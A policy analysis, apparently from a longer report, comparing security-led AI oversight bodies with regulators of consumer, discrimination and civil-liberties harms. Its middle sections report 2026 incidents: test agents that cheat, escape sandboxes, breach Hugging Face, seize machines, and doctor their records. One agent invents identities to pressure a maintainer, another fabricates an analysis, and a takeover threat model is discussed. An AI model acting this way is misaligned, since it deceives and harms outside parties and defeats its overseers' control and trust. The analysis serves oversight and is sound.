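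Two of the four leaders come from security agencies, fewer than one might expect of a body chaired by an intelligence chief. Clayton had been director of national intelligence for only two months. He has also run an agency that protects the public from companies, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he chaired from 2017 to 2020. In that time it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and returned over $3 billion to investors, according to the official biography cited in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). He later prosecuted terrorism and espionage cases in New York.

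Clayton's public statements reflect both parts of his career. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he called AI "a national security issue" in a September interview. He rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, but he also compared AI to aviation and the securities markets, where the government had both promoted an industry and protected the public. He thinks consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harms from AI.

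The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and set up three committees, as CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. A separate working group, under Clayton and the national cyber director, will follow up on the voluntary AI safety accord that companies signed at the White House in September. The Department of Labor will receive reports about effects on workers and the economy.

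This structure gives misalignment a definite place. Besides the planned study of model control, Michael's committee is designing the system companies will use to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks "and other issues". Clayton has said that the force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He also said that a company cannot blame an autonomous system for what it does: "If your product does that, you are responsible." After the visa incident, he told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat.

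The people in charge of this work are less encouraging. Sacks is leading the risk study, and Curi places him and Michael among officials who worry that slower model development or new regulation would hurt American companies. Curi reports that Bessent has encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, but according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, he also called industry leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist. If the force does little about misalignment, opposition to regulation may explain that better than its security mission.

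The force's approach to reporting also favours incidents that look like security breaches. Michael's remit lists hacking and jailbreaks, but a model that quietly gives bad medical advice would have to count as one of the "other issues". In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive made a related complaint about the October guidance, which advises AI developers but not the outside organisations their agents have harmed.

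Domestic harms have a weaker place in the force, though Trump promised outreach to consumers and Ferguson's committee gives the FTC, a consumer regulator, a leading role. How much that role helps depends largely on what the FTC chooses to enforce. Kupor told Axios that he would begin by seeking views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries. None of the force's four leaders comes from an agency whose main job is privacy or civil rights.

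The Justice Department's companion task force has a similar gap. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists representatives from the department's antitrust, civil, criminal, fraud and national security divisions, the FBI and other offices. It does not list the Civil Rights Division, which would be the obvious source of expertise on the lending model. That division can still bring its own cases, but it is not part of the group that will recommend the department's AI priorities.

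Kupor has suggested that the force may recommend dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies. That could work well for domestic harms, since regulators who know lending or employment could handle them while the NSA concentrated on hacking. It could also leave misalignment without a responsible agency, because no existing civilian regulator has it as a core task.

The force has 120 days to report to the president. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or 12 February if counted, as Stan does, from the adoption of its charter on 15 October. It does not appear to have published any findings by the end of November 2026. Its public output was mainly interviews, an account of its first meeting and a warning that it would not tolerate companies reporting incidents late. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan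 cites.

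## The 2026 agent incidents: misaligned behaviour that appeared as hacking

By the time the Super Intelligence Force first met in October 2026, AI agents had already broken into another organisation's computers without anyone telling them to. Such incidents are evidence both for and against the claim that security-led oversight would neglect misalignment. The harm looked like a cyber-attack, which security agencies know how to handle, but its causes lay partly in how a company had trained its models.

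### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to see what the models could do. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

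Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them found they could leave one another messages in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and began asking for help and sharing ways to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

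The agents used weaknesses in the same service to reach the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of its servers, collected credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents then got back into OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full control of a cluster of research machines.

Some agents did not take part. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and left the message board. One agent noted that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as authorisation.

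### What the agents were after

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents were trying to pass the test, not to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

The two accounts differ slightly on why Hugging Face became a target. OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer, the program that marked their answers, worked. The agents had found a way to work out the answer to any task within hours, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to also check how they had reached each answer, so they looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had never built that check into its version, so the attack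 gained them nothing.

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

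The evidence that training caused the misbehaviour comes only from OpenAI. The company set the scope of the outside investigation, which left out the earlier incidents in training and everything after 13 July, and it could redact non-public information. The investigators had six days on site. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. They left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications, because some of the agents under investigation had been practising ways to doctor their own records. METR now wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

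### The UK institute's own incident

On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

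In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities, which it used to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It had also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some task instructions contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. However, in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI does not yet know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

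### Who found the incidents, and how fast

Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light later. Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Techdirt, 2026) describes agents that took over an old German-language wiki, partly by impersonating an administrator, so they could collaborate on tasks. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* covers an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

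| Incident | First sign | Who found it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring on 19 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| AISI's cyber tests | 28 July, three days after the behaviour began | AISI's security team | About a week later |
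| Wiki takeover | May | OpenAI, which seems to have known for months | Early September |
| Email scripts | A few weeks before disclosure | OpenAI | 18 November |

AISI was by far the fastest, ending every run within an hour of the alert. It told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, about the malicious activity and helped remove what the agents had left behind. It also plans an independent review by METR.

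OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to connect it to its own agents. It made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) named only private outside investigators: the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood.

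The US government was slower to respond in public. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Congress in August, reporters asked whether Hugging Face had come up, and he replied "not really", according to notes quoted in *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi. Altman said he was there only to preview a new model, and the other main topic of his trip was a process for releasing frontier models. The October guidance on misbehaving agents from NIST, the NSA and CISA came about three months after the breach, as did the task force's work on incident reporting. The FTC has also been investigating AI developers.

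The early reviews under Executive Order 14409 would probably have missed the Hugging Face case anyway, because they happen before a release and OpenAI was using its research model only inside the company.

### What security work caught and what it missed

Network security staff raised the alarm in both July incidents. As the insider-threat comparison would predict, they could spot suspicious traffic and misused credentials without a theory of misalignment. Responders then took the familiar steps of isolating the machines, revoking the credentials and telling the victims. This is good evidence that a security agency would notice misaligned AI when it behaves like an intruder.

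AISI is studying its incident from both a cybersecurity and an alignment perspective, and is checking past tests for similar behaviour. It concluded that harm can come from capable agents acting beyond their authority as well as from people who misuse them. Although Kyle had renamed the institute to emphasise security, it published one of the clearest official warnings about misalignment.

The early weeks at OpenAI support the critics of security-led oversight. Agents caused an outage in the internal service on 4 July, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The team blocked a route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. The rebuild wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or what the agents were using it for. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message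 board.

The repair fixed the flaws but did not change the agents' behaviour. Better information might have prevented this, since another OpenAI team had seen the warning signs in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI now sends alerts to both researchers and security engineers, and requires staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

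ExploitGym scores would not have revealed the problem either, because the test measures hacking skill and not the tendency to hack unasked. OpenAI built a test of that tendency only after the breach. It found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure when given the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. The same model can look dangerous or fairly safe depending on the set-up, so an overseer would need to test tendencies under several conditions, including those used inside the company.

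The NSA's cyber benchmark has the same blind spot and might carry the same danger. Both July incidents happened during capability tests with some safeguards off, and government testers who want to see a model's full abilities have the same reason to remove safeguards. If something went wrong in a classified test, the public might hear much less about it than AISI disclosed.

### A rehearsal for takeover, or a failure of containment

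Paul Christiano, the former head of AI safety at CAISSI, argued in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that such incidents are early signs of something much worse. He still advises the centre and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking for himself. Christiano sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He puts the chance at about even if developers build AI as fast as they can.

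Christiano argues that developers reward models for high scores in training, and so get models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to score highly. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks none of the available remedies is reliable yet.

According to the summary published with the lectures, the Hugging Face episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. Much of what happened fits that comparison. Agents that were supposed to work alone pooled their discoveries, divided the labour and sought access that would help the group beyond their own tasks. They attacked an outside organisation, then took control of machines belonging to the company that was testing them. The episode differed from a takeover attempt, according to the summary, in that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had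 no ambition to take over completely.

Those are large omissions. A burglar and a revolutionary may both break into a government building, but their different aims matter a great deal. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short version of the joint findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They also got in one another's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop.

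The AISI incident weakens this reassurance because an agent did treat a person as an obstacle. It invented people to win over a maintainer who stood between it and its goal. The model was another company's and may have thought it was in a fictional exercise, but the incident still makes the first missing element look less remote. The remaining disagreement is whether more capable systems, trained in similar ways, would also develop wider ambitions. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports Christiano as saying that the incidents so far caused "very small-scale harms" and that the danger lies in scaling up the same behaviour.

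Moody, by contrast, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures important issues. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. This seems unlikely, because Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI did and a government body then reported similar behaviour in its own tests.

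A better objection is that the agents were tools that people contained badly. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a shared service with security holes. It already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. AISI gave agents open internet access and did not tell them that real people were off limits.

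This view explains why the agents got out, but not why they kept looking for a way out. Better containment would have prevented the breach at OpenAI, but so would agents that gave up on impossible tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Containment alone is also likely to become less reliable, because companies will eventually give agents more access so that they can do useful work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

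An overseer's response would depend on which reading it accepted. If it saw only bad containment, it would require stronger sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access, which security agencies are well qualified to specify. If it also saw misalignment, it would ask how the company trained the model and whether the next one will behave the same way. Christiano said in a November interview that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

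### Misalignment without a break-in

The agent that wrote the email scripts is a borderline case. It never ran them, so no email left the company and outsiders had nothing to report. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist hidden malicious instructions. If so, a security measure may have contributed to misalignment.

Other misaligned behaviour involves no security breach. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to analyse an experiment. When the agent cannot get the result it expects, it makes up part of the analysis and reports success. It has used only files it had permission to use, so there is no unusual traffic or stolen password. The company may then base its next decision on a false result.

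According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic documented an agent that cheated on a task and then widened a confidence interval, the range within which the true value probably lies, so that its answer would "look plausible". The agent's reasoning referred to human review. According to the same summary, about 25 of 44 misalignment incidents involved deception, five of which could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

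Such a case would not trigger an alert for a network security team. Catching it requires someone to rerun the analysis or read the model's reasoning, and to know the subject well enough to recognise a suspiciously wide interval. AISI has researchers who could do this, and it has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

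## Who covers consumer, discrimination and civil-liberties harms

A narrow security mission does little damage if other bodies deal with the harms it leaves out. Kyle relied on this argument when he told MPs that his department was handling bias, and American defenders of a security focus can point to a consumer regulator, federal anti-discrimination agencies and the states. The argument holds only if those bodies have enough legal power and use it.

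### The UK's regulators

At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none exists solely to regulate it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The table covers five of them.

| Harm | Regulator | Main legal power | AI work in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy breaches, unfair automated decisions | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Data protection law | Report on AI agents; preparing a code on automated decisions |
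| Discrimination | Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Equality Act; can demand evidence and support court cases | Backed an Uber Eats driver whom face-recognition software locked out |
| Illegal online content, harm to children | Ofcom | Online Safety Act; fines, and court orders to block services | Investigating the social network X over its chatbot Grok |
| Unfair trading, weak competition | Competition and Markets Authority | Consumer and competition law; since April 2025, fines for consumer-law breaches without a court case | Gave Google's search business, including its AI summaries, a status that allows special rules |
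| Unfair treatment by banks, lenders and insurers | Financial Conduct Authority | Rules for financial firms | Supervised trials of AI with firms; no rules specific to AI |

Three of these regulators explained their position to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). William Malcolm of the ICO said his office had enough power to intervene when something went wrong. A new law will also let the ICO compel witnesses and make companies pay for technical reports by outside experts. Ofcom had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning.

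The EHRC was in a much weaker position. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its problem with AI bias was "less about powers" than about capacity. Its budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its legal duties. Stephenson called this a 35% cut over ten years. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before its 2025 spending review, but never did so with the EHRC. The AI Security Institute's £66 million is almost four times the EHRC's budget for all its work on equality and human rights. The EHRC's budget had already been frozen for more than a decade when the institute was created, so the institute's money didn't come from the EHRC.

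There are also gaps in the law. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom couldn't immediately think of an AI harm that none of the three regulators covered, but he said some chatbots and image generators do not fall squarely within the Online Safety Act. He also said that Ofcom has no power over legal misinformation, except where it harms children, because Parliament deliberately left it out. Neither the ICO nor the EHRC can refuse to let a new AI product on to the market.

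Civil-liberties harms differ because the government itself may cause them. Stephenson cited a Home Office study of the face-matching algorithm that police use on their national database, which found false match rates of up to 9.9% for black women. She also described the tax authority's attempt to find parents who still claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases it flagged, the parents had not permanently left. Police first used live facial recognition in 2016, and ten years later the government was only starting to consider how to regulate it.

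Better testing would solve only part of the problem. A technical institute could measure how often an algorithm wrongly matches black women's faces, but it could not change where the police put their cameras. Stephenson said that police in London had used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger ethnic-minority populations.

### The Joint Committee's proposed regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026, after an inquiry that lasted more than a year. The report concluded that the legal landscape was "patchy and confused" and that AI developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. It credited the government with important steps on some risks, "especially around national security".

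Regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains. The committee wants a comprehensive AI bill and a single independent regulator. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before release, and the regulator could order companies to withdraw dangerous ones. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) adds that the regulator could order remedies in individual cases, so people would not need expensive court action. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the AI Security Institute, which currently relies on their cooperation.

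The committee started from equality and privacy but also took up loss of control. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it recommended prohibiting the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including systems able to evade human control. A body with a civilian, rights-based mission can evidently address risks outside that mission. But a parliamentary committee has no staff or money to divide between the two subjects, so it can recommend action on both without trading one off against the other.

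The government had planned a much narrower law. In July 2024, seven months before the institute's renaming, it promised legislation for developers of "the most powerful" models. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the committee in October 2025 that ministers had described the bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to do little about the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. Ministers therefore chose to focus on frontier systems before they chose to emphasise security.

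The regulators were cautious about a single AI body. Breeze wanted any coordinating body to leave matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom, while Stephenson said the government should first fund the existing regulators properly. The ICO told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Regulators have an interest in keeping their responsibilities, though the EHRC's argument for funding applies whether or not a new body is created. Ministers had two months, until mid-November, to respond to the committee.

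### US federal agencies

Discrimination is the weakest point in the American division of labour. Much of the relevant law concerns disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice excludes far more people from one protected group than from another. An employer that cannot justify such a practice can break the law without intending to discriminate. This doctrine suits AI bias because a model can disadvantage women without anyone designing it to.

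In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. He presented disparate-impact liability as a threat to merit and equal treatment. The order left the underlying statutes in place, and people can still sue under them.

| Harm | Body | Main legal power | Activity since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair or deceptive business practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Inquiry into companion chatbots; investigation of AI developers |
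| Discrimination at work | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and related laws | Withdrew from disparate-impact cases |
| Discrimination in lending, abuses in consumer finance | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and other financial laws | Proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules |
| Intrusion by counterterrorism programmes | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reviews and advice | Lost its quorum in January 2025 |

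The EEOC removed guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025. It later told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September, according to an internal memo that the Associated Press reported. The CFPB's proposal on lending rules followed in November. The biased lending model described earlier would therefore have attracted less federal attention in 2026 than in 2024, regardless of what the NSA did.

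The FTC has been much more active. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to supply information about how their chatbots affect children, including how the companies test and monitor them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). The seven included OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) called the inquiry a rare rebuke from the Trump administration over AI safety, though the orders imposed no penalties.

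A second investigation, which the FTC opened in summer 2026 and confirmed on 30 September, concerns AI developers more generally, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported. In October the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and content on privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

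The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI shows that a consumer regulator can take an interest in misalignment. The FTC could reasonably ask whether a company misled its customers about how well it controlled its agents, even if no adversary was involved. When Keith (2026) described the investigation in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. The case also suggests that dramatic incidents may draw a consumer agency's attention to the same events that occupy security agencies. The FTC's chairman now sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which could reinforce this tendency.

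Civil liberties have less protection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, including some of the NSA's, lost its quorum when Trump removed its three Democratic members. This happened more than a year before Executive Order 14409, so the NSA's lead on AI did not cause it. But that lead made the loss more important, because an agency with early access to powerful AI systems needs independent scrutiny of how it uses them.

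### The states and federal pre-emption

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC on companion chatbots. In October 2026, 40 of them intervened in the bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker, according to the National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026). They wanted any buyer to know about unresolved safety and privacy problems, especially the company's store of intimate conversations with users, many of them children. Several states had already investigated the company after a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Eight attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month under consumer-protection laws.

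Illinois, California and Colorado have rules that affect automated hiring. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and has required them to tell people when they use it. California's civil-rights regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. A separate set of California privacy rules and Colorado's new law both start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The California privacy rules apply only to certain businesses, so many automated systems may fall outside them.

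In May 2026, Colorado repealed its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect and replaced it with a weaker one. The original would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. The replacement drops both requirements, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). It focuses on telling people about automated decisions and giving them a way to challenge the results.

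Federal officials have also tried to restrict state laws directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs", and named Colorado's law as an example, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

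The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026 (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). By then, Colorado had replaced the law that the order criticised. Under the proposal, the FTC would treat a company as deceptive if it secretly steered its system's outputs away from what users asked for or reasonably expected. The FTC (2026) argued that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with this approach.

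The proposal could discourage companies from correcting bias. Suppose a vendor adjusts its hiring model so that career breaks count for less, but doesn't tell its customers. The FTC might regard the adjustment as a hidden distortion. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* identifies a way to satisfy both sets of rules by prominently disclosing that the system gives priority to, for example, complying with state law.

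Lawyers from different political camps doubt the argument for pre-emption. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, writes that the agency has limited power to override state law. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the statement, which it says would violate free speech by making the agency a judge of which AI outputs are accurate. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks that established forms of implied pre-emption fit the FTC Act poorly. Even if the FTC prevailed, its theory would have less effect on Colorado's new law, which mostly requires notices and explanations rather than changes to outputs.

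### One rejected applicant in each system

Imagine a woman who applies for an office job after six years caring for her children. The employer's screening software ranks her near the bottom because it was trained on earlier hires, few of whom had long gaps in their work history. It has no data on her sex, but its treatment of career gaps excludes many more women than men. The employer rejects her without anyone reading her application.

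**In Great Britain**, she could bring an indirect discrimination claim against the employer in an employment tribunal under the Equality Act 2010. She would have to show that the software puts women at a particular disadvantage. The employer would then have to show that using it was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Data protection law lets her request her own data and challenge a fully automated decision, and she could complain to the ICO if the employer refused. The ICO cannot award her compensation, and her own file would not show how the software treated other women.

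The EHRC could help by demanding the employer's data or funding her case. Stephenson said the Uber Eats driver could not have afforded his case without its support. But the EHRC's budget is frozen, so it can help only a few people. The Joint Committee's proposed regulator would provide a cheaper remedy only if it had enough staff to handle individual complaints.

Under US federal law, she would first file a Title VII charge with the EEOC. The agency would probably not pursue a disparate-impact case, but it could give her a letter allowing her to sue. In court she would need statistics showing that the software excluded women disproportionately. The employer would then have to show that its method was job-related and necessary for the business. She could obtain the data through the lawsuit, but she would need a lawyer willing to take the case before seeing that data.

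*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a California federal court, shows that private plaintiffs can advance discrimination claims without the EEOC suing for them. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 the judge allowed claims against Workday itself to proceed, and in 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. She has not found that the software discriminated.

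Federal credit-reporting law might also help if an outside company compiled the applicant's score. In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that such scores could count as consumer reports, which would require an employer to get her permission and give her a chance to dispute them. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025. The statute still exists, but she would have to persuade a court to interpret it that way.

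**In Illinois**, she could complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and later go to court. The employer would have to tell her that it had used AI, but not how the AI had scored other women.

**In California**, she could complain to the Civil Rights Department under the state's employment discrimination law. State regulations require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, so the evidence should still exist when investigators ask for it. Investigators can also consider whether the employer tested its software for bias.

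**In Colorado**, from January 2027, an employer would have to tell job applicants that it uses automated tools. The law covers software that ranks or scores people if its output affects the decision, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026). Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer would have to explain the software's role and how she could ask for a person to reconsider. She could correct a wrong date in her employment history but could not demand a correction to her score, because the right to correct data excludes opinions, predictions and scores, according to Jones Walker.

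She could not sue under this law because only the state attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). A federal court order requested by both sides in a lawsuit bars the attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period. She could still bring a claim under Colorado's ordinary discrimination law. A court would then divide liability between employer and vendor by fault, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law* (2026).

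The applicant's main difficulty in all these systems is finding out what happened. Colorado gives her the most information about her own rejection, while Illinois has a clearer ban on discriminatory effects. Neither automatically gives her the figures for other applicants that she would need to prove the software disadvantages women.

### How much the institutes' change explains

Neither the UK nor the US safety institute ever had enforcement powers. Even before they were renamed, the applicant could not have complained to them, and they could not have ordered the employer to stop using the software, so their shift to security did not take any legal remedy away from her.

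Most of the gaps have causes other than security-led oversight. The EHRC's frozen budget and the omissions from the Online Safety Act predate the UK institute. In the US, the retreat from disparate impact reflects the administration's opposition to the doctrine, and Trump ordered the retreat before the Commerce Department renamed the American institute. Colorado's retreat is harder to explain, because the federal government had attacked the state's law but employers had also objected to it since 2024.

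A security argument may still have contributed indirectly. Executive Order 14365 justifies its attack on state AI laws partly by saying that American leadership in AI promotes national security. Officials who believe the country is racing a foreign rival can present anti-discrimination rules as an obstacle, even if no security agency has asked them to remove them. Assigning discrimination to a separate regulator could keep security work from crowding it out within an agency, but would not prevent this kind of pressure.

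The institutes' change deprived regulators of some possible technical help. If the UK institute had kept testing models for biased outputs, in line with its 2023 plan, the EHRC could have used the results to decide which hiring tools to investigate. This would have helped the EHRC more than Ofcom, which has its own AI specialists. But the lost help was mostly promised rather than already available, because the institute had published little on bias beyond a February 2024 case study, which found biased outputs from language models.

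Even a good test of a general-purpose model would not have proved the applicant's case, because an employer may add its own instructions and training data. A model that treats career gaps fairly in a laboratory might treat them unfairly in that employer's system. The test would be most useful at the start of an investigation, as a reason to demand the employer's records.

In the US, the clearest technical loss was the EEOC's removal of its AI guidance. NIST's voluntary framework was also directly linked to discrimination law through Colorado's original act, which would have given companies a defence if they followed a recognised framework such as NIST's and found and fixed their violations. This gave employers a reason to use NIST's methods for managing bias, but Colorado removed the defence when it rewrote the law. The White House's instruction to delete references to diversity from the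 framework may make it less useful to civil-rights investigators.

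## Security framing as a way to protect frontier safety work

Some people who worried about misalignment accepted the institutes' new names, and a few welcomed them. They thought "safety" had become a political liability and that research on the most dangerous systems would last longer if governments called it security. If they were right, comparing the renamed institutes with broad safety institutes is unfair, because by 2025 broad safety institutes may no longer have been politically possible.

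### Vance's speech in Paris

US Vice-President JD Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The summit series had begun at Bletchley in 2023 under the title of AI safety, which he made a point of rejecting. According to Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), his four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of "ideological bias", and that policy would favour workers. The best-known line, in The Spectator's *Read*, was that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

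Vance said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He also listed national security among the things AI would improve. People who wanted to keep testing models could see that the new administration preferred the word "security" to "safety".

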